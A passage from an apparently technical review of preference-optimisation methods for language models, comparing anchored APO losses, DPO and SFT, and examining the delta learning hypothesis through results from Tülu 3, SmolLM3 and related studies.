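The best support for anchoring comes from comparing the two APO losses, because which one did better depended on the data. On both versions of the benchmark, APO-down's mean score was more than two points above APO-zero's with the off-policy data, but about eight points below it with the CLAIR data.

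Pulling the model towards weak responses also looks like a mistake. With the off-policy data, APO-zero, paired KTO and SFT had lower means than DPO on both versions, and all three reduced the AlpacaEval win rate. SFT's win rate collapsed, partly because the model's answers became more than 12,000 characters longer on average.

APO-down's lead over plain DPO is much less secure. On the June version, its best checkpoint was 1.6 points ahead, or about 16 of the 988 questions. On the August version, it led by 0.5 points for the best checkpoint and 0.7 for the mean. Scores within each run varied by about a point between checkpoints, and the researchers chose the best of 18 checkpoints using the benchmark itself, which favours lucky results. On AlpacaEval, DPO was slightly ahead. All of these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model.

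Even the harm from off-policy data depends on the questions. With this data, four of the five objectives had negative means on the June questions, but all five had positive means on the August questions. An overall gain can also include losses on some kinds of questions. The best APO-down model trained on this data answered 43.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly, up from 34.3%, but its score on MMLU questions fell from 43.7% to 36.8%.

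Some of the printed numbers cannot be right. SFT's best June result with the off-policy data is lower than its mean, and its June results for the on-policy and CLAIR data are identical to the last digit. With the stronger-preferred data, APO-zero's mean goes from −2.72 in June to −12.02 in August, while APO-down's goes from −12.51 to +0.16. The two August rows were probably swapped. None of these errors affects the comparison between APO-down and DPO, but they make the SFT results less trustworthy.

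The stronger-preferred data also shows that knowing the quality of the chosen response isn't enough to pick a loss. APO-zero should have worked well because GPT-4-turbo's answers were better than Llama's, but it lowered the June score, as did every other loss that contrasts two responses. Only SFT helped. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to differences between the answers that have nothing to do with quality. Training can lower a contrastive loss through any difference between two answers, and answers written independently by two models have many such irrelevant differences. The two answers in a pair shared 24% of their tokens on average in this data, against 43% for CLAIR.

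Neither APO-zero nor APO-down clearly outperformed the other with the on-policy data, whose chosen responses are only slightly better than Llama's average. APO-zero had the higher best score on both versions, while APO-down had the higher mean. APO-down also gained more on AlpacaEval, 7.6 points compared with 5.5 for APO-zero.

### SmolLM3 and other uses

The best-documented use of APO outside that experiment is in training Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. For the reasoning mode, Hugging Face took chosen responses from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. For direct answers, it used an existing public preference dataset.

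Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes choosing a loss by training with several for one epoch and measuring the results on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. APO-zero raised the score by 15 to 20 percentage points over the fine-tuned model and also did best overall on tests unrelated to the training data. Scores stayed fairly stable from 2,000 to 340,000 pairs, though performance in reasoning mode fell beyond 100,000.

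A model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen reasoning responses for a model with 3 billion, so this was the situation APO-zero was designed for. Its success doesn't show what to do with a model that is better than its data. It does contrast with the stronger-preferred result, where a much better model also supplied the chosen responses. Two differences may matter. SmolLM3's chosen and rejected responses both came from Qwen models, so they probably differed less in style, and the rejected responses were not SmolLM3's own.

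Despite these gains, SmolLM3 got worse at handling long documents. The team traced this mainly to an earlier training stage and partly to preference data that stopped at 24,000 tokens. They repaired the damage by averaging the model's parameters with those of an earlier checkpoint, using weights of 0.9 and 0.1. In later experiments on direct answers, reinforcement learning nearly doubled APO's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

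The playbook also reports that values of β below 0.1 made the model worse than it was before preference training, and cites this as evidence for following the preference data more closely. But in the standard formula, a smaller β allows more drift from the reference model, so the result looks more like evidence against drifting too far.

A study of speech models supports that reading. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, used recordings of human readers as chosen responses and the model's own speech as rejected ones. With APO-zero, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 made the log-probability of the model's original outputs fall about 18 times as much. The same change in β raised the share of words that a speech recognizer got wrong from 4.6% to 29.8% with DPO, but left it at about 3.7% with APO-zero.

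These recordings weren't clearly better than the speech that the model, CosyVoice, already produced. They scored lower on an automatic measure of sound quality. They were easier to understand, but most of that advantage disappeared once the researchers converted them into the model's speech tokens. APO-zero nevertheless got fewer words wrong (3.7%) than DPO at the usual β of 0.1 (4.6%), and slightly fewer than the model before preference training (3.9%). The study did not include APO-down.

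The results were less favourable for the second model, GPT-SoVITS. APO-zero made the human recordings more likely, as intended, but word errors rose from 9.5% to 11.8% on the main test and fell from 4.3% to 3.8% on another. DPO reduced CosyVoice's errors to 3.3% when synthetic speech from a stronger system replaced the recordings, even though it made the chosen speech less likely. Vu and colleagues conclude that the likelihood of the chosen responses cannot show whether training has helped.

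For very small models, the choice of loss may hardly matter. In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 32.9% before training, 34.4% after DPO and 34.0% after APO-zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. It reached 36.0% with their own variant, which stops training on a response once its probability has changed by a set amount.

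### Can the anchor change from pair to pair?

Where the quality of a dataset is uneven, a single anchor for all the pairs will be wrong for some of them. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, let training find a separate threshold a(x) for each prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UAPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(r_c - a(x)\big) - \log\sigma\big(a(x) - r_r\big)$$

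The loss pushes the chosen response's reward above the threshold and the rejected one's below it. One of the paper's examples shows why a fixed threshold would fail. In a version of the method that uses no reference model, the chosen response to a request for machine-learning code had a reward of −11.3, while the threshold for a simple task about prime numbers was −10.8. Using that threshold for both prompts would have classed the better coding answer as bad.

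Compared with DPO, the learned anchor raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.6 points for Mistral-7B and 1.4 for Gemma-2-9B, and made no difference for Llama-3-8B. On Arena-Hard, it lowered the scores of the Mistral and Llama models by about two points.

This anchor also serves a different purpose from APO's. It separates the better response from the worse one without comparing either to the current model's responses. A pair scored 8 and 6 and a pair scored 10 and 8 can both satisfy it, whether the model's own responses would score 9 or 5. The anchor also doesn't determine whether the chosen response should become more likely. In the training run that the researchers plot, the chosen response's reward fell, but more slowly than the rejected one's.

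D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest a more direct method for future work, in which a reward model scores each pair before training and the developer applies whichever APO loss suits it. To choose the loss, the developer also needs to estimate the model's own level on the same prompt by sampling and scoring a few of its responses, much as Morimura and colleagues did to filter out weak pairs. Pairs that their filter would discard could then be trained on with APO-down.

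As with that filter, the estimate will often be wrong for pairs close to the model's level. If both responses in a pair come from the model and a perfect judge picks the better one, a single fresh sample will beat the chosen response a third of the time. The chosen response will fall below the model's median quality a quarter of the time. A rule based on either comparison would therefore apply APO-down to many on-policy pairs, which would do little harm, judging by the Llama results. The same mistake with CLAIR-like pairs would do far more harm, so a cautious rule would use APO-down only when the model's own responses are clearly better than the chosen one.

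## How can a model improve from pairs in which both responses are worse than its own?

Anchored objectives treat a chosen response below the model's own level as a danger to guard against. According to the delta learning hypothesis of Geng and colleagues, such responses can still be useful, even with ordinary DPO. Let μ(x, y) be the quality of response y to prompt x, on whatever measure the developer cares about. The hypothesis is that natural preference pairs exist, with μ(x, y_c) greater than μ(x, y_r), that meet two conditions:

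1. The chosen response is no better than what the model can already produce, so supervised fine-tuning on it hurts the model or at best does not help.
2. Preference training on the pair improves the model beyond the quality of the chosen response.

Suppose a model's responses usually score 9 and the preferred response in a pair scores 8, so the preferred response is worse than the model's own. Scoring above 8 after training would not be evidence of improvement, because the model already did that before training. It has improved only if it now scores above its usual 9. The hypothesis is only that some of these pairs improve the model, not that every correctly labelled pair does.

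In the earlier toy model, raising the probability of the 8 lowered the probability of the 9. A model can improve beyond the 9 only through shared parameters, which let it generalise from the contrast between the 8 and the 6 to answers better than either.

### Wrong answers and small models

Two papers from October 2024 gave early evidence that a model can improve from pairs in which both responses are worse than its own. In the first, *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained a model only on wrong answers. They sampled ten answers per question, discarded the correct ones and had a language model rank the rest by how wrong they were. For example, if the shortest path through a network has length 5, a path of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11. They then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 4,000 pairs, using the less wrong answer in each pair as the preferred one.

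The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three of the four tasks, for pairs made from Llama's own answers. GPT-4o scored the wrong answers, and the researchers kept the 10% of pairs with the largest score gaps.

| Task | Before training | Wrong over wrong | Right over wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 14.2 | 29.2 | 15.3 |
| Filling blanks from known facts | 55.5 | 58.4 | 80.5 |
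| Common sense | 66.9 | 68.1 | 69.2 |

Each test set had only about 40 to 60 questions, so the small gains are weak evidence. The doubling on shortest paths is more impressive, but Llama got 86% of those questions wrong before training, so a nearly right answer was probably better than its usual one. Yao and colleagues therefore showed that a model can learn to answer correctly without seeing a correct answer, but not that it can learn from answers worse than its own.

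In the second paper, Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, transferred a change from a small model to a large one. They first trained the small model on preferences, then trained the large model so that

$$\gamma \log\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{large}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\text{large}}} \approx \log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}^{\text{small}}}{\pi_{\text{before}}^{\text{small}}}$$

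The right-hand side is the small model's implicit reward divided by β. It measures how preference training changed the small model, regardless of how capable that model is, and γ controls how strongly the large model follows that change. The method raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's win rate on Arena-Hard from 39.7% to 49.6%. It requires no preference pairs at this stage, and it worked even when the training text consisted of rejected responses. But the small model had learned from ordinary preference data, so weak responses were not the only source of the signal.

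### UltraFeedback without its strongest models

Geng and colleagues first compared SFT and DPO directly. They removed every response in UltraFeedback by a model rated above 1,100 on Chatbot Arena, including those by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The best of the 14 remaining models was Vicuna-33B, rated 1,091. They trained two Llama models, rated 1,103 and 1,176, either with SFT on the chosen responses or with DPO on the pairs. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

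| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The contrast between SFT and DPO is large, but the 8B model's gain over its starting point is only 0.6 points. Its IFEval score rose 2.9 points, more than half of the net gain summed over the eight benchmarks. It got slightly worse on two of the other seven.

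The filter relies on ratings of whole models, so some chosen responses may still have been better than Llama's own. The 8B model leads Vicuna by 85 Elo points, which corresponds to winning only about 62% of comparisons. The fall after SFT doesn't prove that the chosen responses were worse either, because Huang and colleagues found that imitating a much better model can cause a similar fall. Some of DPO's gain may therefore have come from chosen responses that were better than Llama's.

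### Three headings over two

In their next experiment, Geng and colleagues removed that doubt by defining a response's quality as something they could count, the number of sections with bold headings. When asked to include bold sections, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. They then had the model write responses with exactly two, three or nine sections and trained on various combinations.

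| Training | Chosen | Rejected | Sections written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

In each pair, the preferred response had three sections and the other had two, both fewer than the model usually wrote. Training the model to imitate either kind of response lowered its section count, but training it with DPO to prefer three sections to two raised the count almost fourteenfold. Reversing the preference nearly eliminated the headings, and training on pairs with equal counts had little effect, so the increase came from the direction of the comparison, not from DPO itself.

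This is clear evidence that the model both extrapolated and overshot. In one sample answer after training, it made almost every word its own bold heading. No reader would want that, but nothing in the loss discouraged it, because three sections beat two in the pairs and no pair showed more sections being worse. Kim and colleagues' theorem about win rates leads us to expect this when one kind of response wins every comparison, since training never stops pushing the model toward it.

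The choice of measure probably accounts for part of the effect's size. Even SFT on responses with nine sections produced an average of 24.6, which imitation can't explain, so a minority of answers with extremely many sections may have inflated the averages. A count of headings also has no upper limit, unlike the percentage of questions answered correctly.

### The model's own answers as the chosen ones

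The third experiment, the label-reversal test described earlier, measured general quality instead of a single feature. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 3B model from the same family both answered 50,000 prompts, always picking the most likely next token. Training the 8B model to prefer its own responses raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while training it with the labels reversed lowered the score to 63.2. With the original labels, the chosen responses were exactly what the 8B model already wrote when picking the most likely tokens, so it had no better responses to learn from.

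SFT on the same responses lowered the average to 62.7. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model fitted the responses too closely and lost some of its broader abilities.

DPO improved scores on seven of the eight benchmarks, but mostly by less than a point. IFEval rose by 1.8 points, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by 1.3. Excluding IFEval would reduce the average gain from 0.4 points to under 0.3. Geng and colleagues chose the training settings using only one of the benchmarks, GSM8K, which limits how much that choice could have inflated scores on the other seven. But they report one result per condition, and a different random seed might produce a 0.4-point change. The 1.1-point difference between the two label directions is better evidence that the contrast mattered than the gain over the untrained model is.

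### Matching Tülu 3

The largest gains came from a full-scale training recipe. Tülu 3 is a family of open models built on Llama 3, and its developers published their preference data. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, count 22 models in the pool that supplied the responses in that data, including GPT-4o and models with at least 70 billion parameters. Scoring the responses with GPT-4o cost about $10,000.

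Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced all the responses. In each of about 265,000 pairs, one small model wrote the chosen response and an even smaller model from the same family wrote the rejected one. When the larger of the two was a 3B model, generating the responses took about 6% of the original computation. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks, and Tülu-3-8B-SFT scored 57.2 before preference training.

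| Preference data | Score of chosen responses' model | Score of rejected responses' model | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | many stronger models | many models | 63.0 |

Training on the best weak dataset worked as well as training on the original. Its 0.4-point lead means little, because the researchers picked the best of five random seeds for that run, as Tülu 3's developers had done for theirs. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-4o gave the chosen responses in the original data an average of 4.44 and those by Qwen 3B an average of 3.98.

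The best result is an imperfect test of the hypothesis, though, because Qwen 3B's average was slightly above Tülu's and it scored higher on seven of the 11 benchmarks. On the MATH benchmark, Qwen 3B scored 63.1 and Tülu 31.2, so Tülu's rise to 42.6 may simply have come from learning from a model that was better at math. On AlpacaEval 2, however, Tülu's win rate rose from 12.2% to 36.1%, twice Qwen 3B's 17.8%. This benchmark accounted for about a third of the overall gain.

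Qwen 1.5B is a better test, because its average was 11.4 points below Tülu's. It was worse than Tülu on nine benchmarks, and training on its responses improved Tülu on eight of them. Most of these gains were under two points, but Tülu's GSM8K score rose from 76.0 to 79.8, and its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose from 46.8 to 52.1. This is the paper's strongest evidence that a model can improve by training on responses from a clearly weaker one.

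For the Llama pairs, Geng and Lambert compare scores only on GSM8K, where Llama 3B scored 75.7%, just below Tülu's 76.0%. SFT on Llama 3B's responses reduced Tülu's score to 70.3%, and SFT on Llama 1B's reduced it to 46.4%. DPO on pairs of these responses raised Tülu's score to 81.5%.

Some of the Qwen pairs suggest what Tülu could have learned. One prompt asks how many cupcakes are left after a pupil who brought 30 gives one to everybody in class. Qwen 1.5B counted only the 24 pupils present and answered 6. Qwen 3B also counted the teacher and the teacher's aide and answered 4. In another pair, both models gave the right answer, but only Qwen 3B explained it. An 8B model can count everyone and explain its answers, but it may not do so every time. Geng and colleagues found no single difference common to all the pairs.

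The recipe also raised a second starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with the 54.8 it reached with its own strongly supervised data. Tülu reached 62.4 with SimPO, a loss similar to DPO but without a reference model.

### Labels from model size

In all of these small-model pairs, the larger model's response was the chosen one, and no judge compared the two. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023) had already used the same rule to produce comparisons for training a reward model.

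The size rule, which prefers the larger model's response, is often wrong about individual pairs, since the smaller model sometimes gives the better answer. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the pairs of Qwen 3B and 1.5B responses, it agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of them. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the size rule.

In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked the rule against known correct answers. On mathematics questions, across three model families, the larger model's answer was correct in about 66% of pairs with exactly one correct answer. For questions that required searching for information, the figure was 85% to 89%. The check was inconclusive for most pairs, usually because both answers were wrong.

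The labels were still good enough to improve Qwen3-8B. Its average on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 72.5 to between 73.3 and 77.2, depending on which family supplied the mathematics pairs, although every model that supplied responses scored below it. Tülu's 8B model also improved with all three families. But pairs from two families of search models did not help. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer the 7B ZeroSearch model's responses to the 3B model's lowered its score on a search benchmark by 1.3 points. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two ZeroSearch models had trained in simulated environments of different difficulty and so differed in ways other than quality.

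Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. In the original preference data for OLMo2-1B, a judge had ranked responses from many models. They regenerated the responses with just two models, one larger and one smaller. The original data improved OLMo2-1B-SFT by an average of 4.8 points over four benchmarks, while the two-model versions lowered its average by 0.1 points across several pairs of models. Six other models also did better with the original data than with a two-model version, which made three of them worse.

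These findings are hard to reconcile with the success on OLMo-2-7B. Tuning may explain part of the difference, since Geng and colleagues searched over more settings, including the amount of data. Curci and colleagues attribute their results to features such as length and formatting that reveal which of the two models wrote a response. Their experiments tested the size rule more than the hypothesis, because the models that wrote the chosen responses were all larger than OLMo2-1B. But the experiments show that choosing the larger model's response does not always improve the model being trained, even when that response is better on average.

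### A theorem about two weak teachers

Geng and colleagues also proved that learning from two weak teachers can work in a much simpler setting, *logistic regression*. Here a model is a list of d numbers, θ, and has to give each input x, another list of d numbers, the label 1 or 0. It picks 1 if the inner product of θ and x is positive. A perfect model θ* always gives the correct label. If the inputs come from a standard normal distribution, a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and that of θ*:

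$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos \alpha}{\pi}$$

where α is the cosine of the angle. A perfect model has α = 1 and a coin toss has α = 0.

A student with cosine α_0 learns from two teachers with cosines α_c and α_r, where α_c is greater than α_r. Both may be worse than the student. For each input, the training raises the log-probability of the better teacher's label and lowers that of the worse teacher's. If the teachers agree, the two terms cancel and the student learns nothing. If they disagree, the student's parameters move by x or −x. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves in the direction

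$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

The part of v that points along θ* has length α_c − α_r. This is positive however bad the teachers are, provided that the one labelled better really is better on average. The rest of v is perpendicular to θ* and comes from the teachers' errors. Write e_0 and e_v for the perpendicular parts of the student's direction (scaled to length 1) and of v. Some amount of training is then certain to help if

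$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,(e_0 \cdot e_v) > 0$$

The first term is the useful signal, which grows with the quality gap and shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The second is the harm from teacher errors that reinforce the student's own. It is positive, and so harmful, only if the better teacher shares more of the student's errors than the worse teacher does. If the worse teacher shares more of them, moving away from that teacher helps correct the student.

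High dimension helps because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. Their inner product typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. So if the teachers' errors are random, the harmful term almost vanishes when d is large, while the useful term stays the same. Geng and colleagues calculate that above 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% can improve a student with 80% accuracy.

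### Why training has to stop

A positive κ guarantees only that the student improves at first. The student moves along the straight line θ_0 + λv, so the longer it trains, the more its direction resembles v, including the errors in v.

The table uses the formulas to show the student's accuracy as it moves, for the 80%, 70% and 60% example. The student starts with length 1, and λ measures how far it has moved. The middle column assumes that all three models' errors are unrelated, as is typical of random models in high dimensions. The last column assumes that the two teachers err in the same direction and that the student's errors are unrelated to theirs.

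| Distance λ | Unrelated errors | Teachers share errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.08 | 80.2% | 80.4% |
| 0.16 | 80.0% | 80.8% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 83.9% |
| 6 | 60.2% | 87.4% |
| Unlimited | 57.0% | 85.0% |

With unrelated errors, the student gains at most 0.2 points, and training twice as long as it takes to reach that peak eliminates the gain. Unlimited training leaves the student worse than either teacher. A student that started at 90% would gain at most about 0.02 points.

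When the teachers share their errors, subtracting one from the other removes most of those errors and leaves mainly a difference in quality. The student can then gain more than seven points, and it ends up better than it started even with unlimited training. This may be one reason to take both responses from the same model family, as Geng and colleagues did. This result also fits the ZeroSearch failure, if those two models differed in more than quality.

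### From classifiers to language models

The theorem proves that neither teacher has to be better than the student, but not that this is why Tülu improved. With random teachers, the case the theorem covers most naturally, the gain in the example is a fraction of a point, whereas Tülu gained six points. Either the errors of related language models largely cancel, or something else contributes, such as the model learning to use abilities it already had.

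The assumption of random errors is also doubtful for language models, because they learn from much of the same text. Two capable models may repeat the same plausible misconception while a tiny one answers at random. The better teacher would then share more of the student's errors than the worse one. Training is harmful in this case, and adding dimensions would not fix the problem.

The loss in the proof is also simpler than DPO's. It has no reference model and no weight that shrinks as the two responses move apart, so it pushes them apart equally strongly throughout training. The proof also assumes only two possible labels, so lowering the probability of one must raise that of the other. In a language model, the probability can instead go to a third response that was not in any comparison, as happened when training on pairs of refusals made models refuse less.

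Finally, the length of training in the proof depends on κ, which in turn depends on the perfect model θ*. A developer doesn't have θ* and can't tell when to stop from the direction of improvement alone. Geng and colleagues had to find good stopping points for Tülu by training on several amounts of data and testing the results. A subset of the pairs usually worked slightly better than all of them.

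## How good must the chosen response be, and how large the gap?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that DPO's success depends mainly on the quality of the chosen responses, and much less on the gap between chosen and rejected responses. This is nearly the opposite of what we might expect if a model can learn from the contrast between two weak responses, since developers could then focus on widening the gap instead of finding better chosen responses. Both this study and the one by Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so the starting model can't explain the disagreement.

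### The case for better chosen responses

Pan and colleagues derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two fixed distributions:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{rejected}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the rejected responses come from the reference model and β is 1, π_ref cancels and the trained model exactly reproduces the distribution of chosen responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve and consider it unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than those responses.

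But the formula gives that limit only in this special case. The table shows an invented example in which every answer scores 9, 8 or 6 and β is 1.

| | Score 9 | Score 8 | Score 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 80% | 15% | 5% | 8.70 |
| Chosen responses | 10% | 60% | 30% | 7.50 |
| A weaker model's responses | 2% | 38% | 60% | 6.82 |
| After training, model's own responses rejected | 10% | 60% | 30% | 7.50 |
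| After training, weaker model's responses rejected | 94% | 6% | 1% | 8.93 |

The chosen responses are the same in both runs. Rejecting the model's own responses lowers its mean to 7.50. Rejecting the weaker model's responses raises the mean above its starting level, because 9s are five times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones. The formula is therefore equally compatible with delta learning and with a ceiling. A smaller β makes both effects larger. At β = 0.1, the means become 6.1 and 9.0.

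Pan and colleagues also show that DPO comes close to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when the chosen responses stay fixed and the rejected ones always come from the current model. Averaged over a model's own samples, the gradient of the log-probability is zero, because the probabilities must add up to 1. While the DPO weight is still about one half for every pair, the downward pushes on the rejected responses therefore cancel on average, and only the pull towards the chosen responses remains. In their test on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO raised Tülu's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7% to 37.6%, and SFT on the same chosen responses raised it to 35.8%. If a model already outperforms the chosen responses, the same equivalence would mean that this form of DPO pulls it towards worse responses, as SFT would.

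The main experiments used ordinary offline DPO. A reward model ranked five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts from best to worst. The scores below are averages on the reward model's scale, where most responses score below zero.

| Chosen | Rejected | Chosen score | Gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | −0.93 | 7.61 | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | −0.93 | 3.97 | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | −0.93 | 3.25 | 34.2% |
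| Best | High | −0.93 | 2.29 | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | −3.22 | 5.32 | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | −4.18 | 4.36 | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | −4.90 | 3.64 | 25.8% |

Making the chosen response better raised the win rate by 10.7 percentage points and widened the gap between the two responses by 4.0 points. Making the rejected response worse widened the gap more, by 5.3 points, but raised the win rate by only 2.9 percentage points.

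A further experiment separated the two factors more cleanly by holding the gap at about 3.5 and raising the average chosen score from −5.15 to −2.98. The win rate increased from 24.3% to 33.0%. Pan and colleagues then kept the chosen responses identical and changed only the rejected ones. Widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 percentage points to the win rate, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 in another data set added 0.8. These results are good evidence that chosen quality mattered more than the gap for AlpacaEval. Chosen quality had a smaller effect on other benchmarks. At the 3.5-point gap, the better chosen responses added about three points on MMLU and IFEval and 0.7 on GSM8K.

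### The case for a wider gap

Geng and colleagues varied the gap by pairing seven Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They built a data set from each of the 21 possible pairs, always using the larger model's response as the chosen one. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, and the gap is the difference between the two models' average scores.

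After DPO, Tülu's average score on 11 benchmarks rose as the gap between chosen and rejected responses widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off at larger gaps. The original Tülu 3 preference data followed the same trend, although its developers had built it quite differently.

To study how the quality of the chosen responses matters, Geng and colleagues compared the most successful data set for each chosen model. Once the chosen model was about as good as Tülu, using a better one added little to the gains from DPO. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than Tülu, and its gains kept growing with that model's strength. Even so, DPO with the 3B model's responses as chosen improved Tülu more than SFT on the 72B model's responses did. Tülu had already been through SFT on strong data, which may have left less for further SFT to add.

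The quality of the chosen responses still mattered when they were worse than Tülu's own. Training Tülu to prefer Qwen 1.5B's responses yielded a 2.1-point gain, less than the gap between chosen and rejected responses would predict. Geng and colleagues attribute this to how much weaker Qwen 1.5B was than Tülu.

Taking the best data set for each chosen model favours the larger models, because the 72B model provides the chosen responses in six data sets, the 3B model in two and the 1.5B model in only one. The levelling-off is more convincing because it appeared despite this advantage. But the evidence for the 1.5B model's shortfall comes from a single data set.

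### When preferring the better model did harm

Training on two of the 21 data sets made Tülu worse. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72B model. The rejected responses came from the 32B model in one and the 14B model in the other. In both runs, Tülu became less likely to produce the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

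They offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it. It also doesn't fully explain the pattern, because the 32B and 14B models are both stronger than Tülu too, yet training Tülu to prefer the 32B model's responses to the 14B model's didn't push it below its starting score. Perhaps the 72B model's responses also differed from the others in some way unrelated to quality. Repeating the two runs with a loss that stops the likelihood of the chosen responses from falling would test the hypothesis. If Tülu still got worse, that fall would probably not be the cause.

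### Pairs from the model's own range

Unlike the previous two studies, *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured quality relative to what the trained model itself usually writes. The researchers sampled 200 responses per prompt from the model being trained, scored them with a reward model, and calculated the mean and standard deviation (SD) of the scores for each prompt. They then picked seven responses per prompt: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two SDs on either side of it. These give 21 pairings, and the researchers trained four models on each, for a total of 84 runs.

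In most cases, the best pairing had a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean score and a rejected response two standard deviations below it. The highest-scoring response also worked well as the chosen one. The next table comes from a repeat of the experiment with 400 samples per prompt on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a length-controlled win rate of 23.8% on AlpacaEval 2 before training.

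| Rejected response | Chosen: highest | Chosen: mean + 2 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Mean − 2 SD | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| Mean − 1 SD | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| Mean + 1 SD | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Mean + 2 SD | 28.4% | |

When the rejected response was nearly as good as the chosen one, most of the gain disappeared. But when the chosen response was the highest-scoring one, it made little difference whether the rejected response scored at the mean or two standard deviations below it. This resembles the levelling-off found by Geng and colleagues and the small effect of rejected responses found by Pan and colleagues.

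Widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses helped only up to a point. Developers often pair the best of several samples with the worst, and Xiao and colleagues found that the trained model's win rate was 45.2% with five samples, 46.9% with 20 and 42.0% with 400. They suspect overfitting, since these extreme pairs gave the lowest training loss. A response that ranks last out of 400 may also be flawed in some unusual way, so learning to avoid it would improve few ordinary answers.

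Their remedy is to choose the best of all the samples but reject the worst of only five. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for the response two standard deviations below the mean. If the scores are normally distributed, it is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below, but judging by the table, the difference hardly matters. With this method, results generally improved as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200, so improving the chosen response helped once the rejected one was suitable.

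The runs with poor chosen responses are the most relevant to models that are better than their data. In 12 of the 84 runs, even the chosen response was one or two SDs below the model's own mean. None of the 84 models finished with a lower win rate than it started with. This supports the idea that DPO can use chosen responses below the model's usual level without harming the model, at least on AlpacaEval and when the model wrote the responses itself. Those responses were in the model's own style, unlike responses from an old public data set.

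### Can both conclusions be right?

Pan and colleagues don't report how Tülu's own responses scored on their reward model. But SFT on the best responses nearly tripled Tülu's AlpacaEval win rate, so by that measure those responses were better than Tülu's. Their highest results therefore fall outside delta learning, in which a model learns from responses no better than its own.

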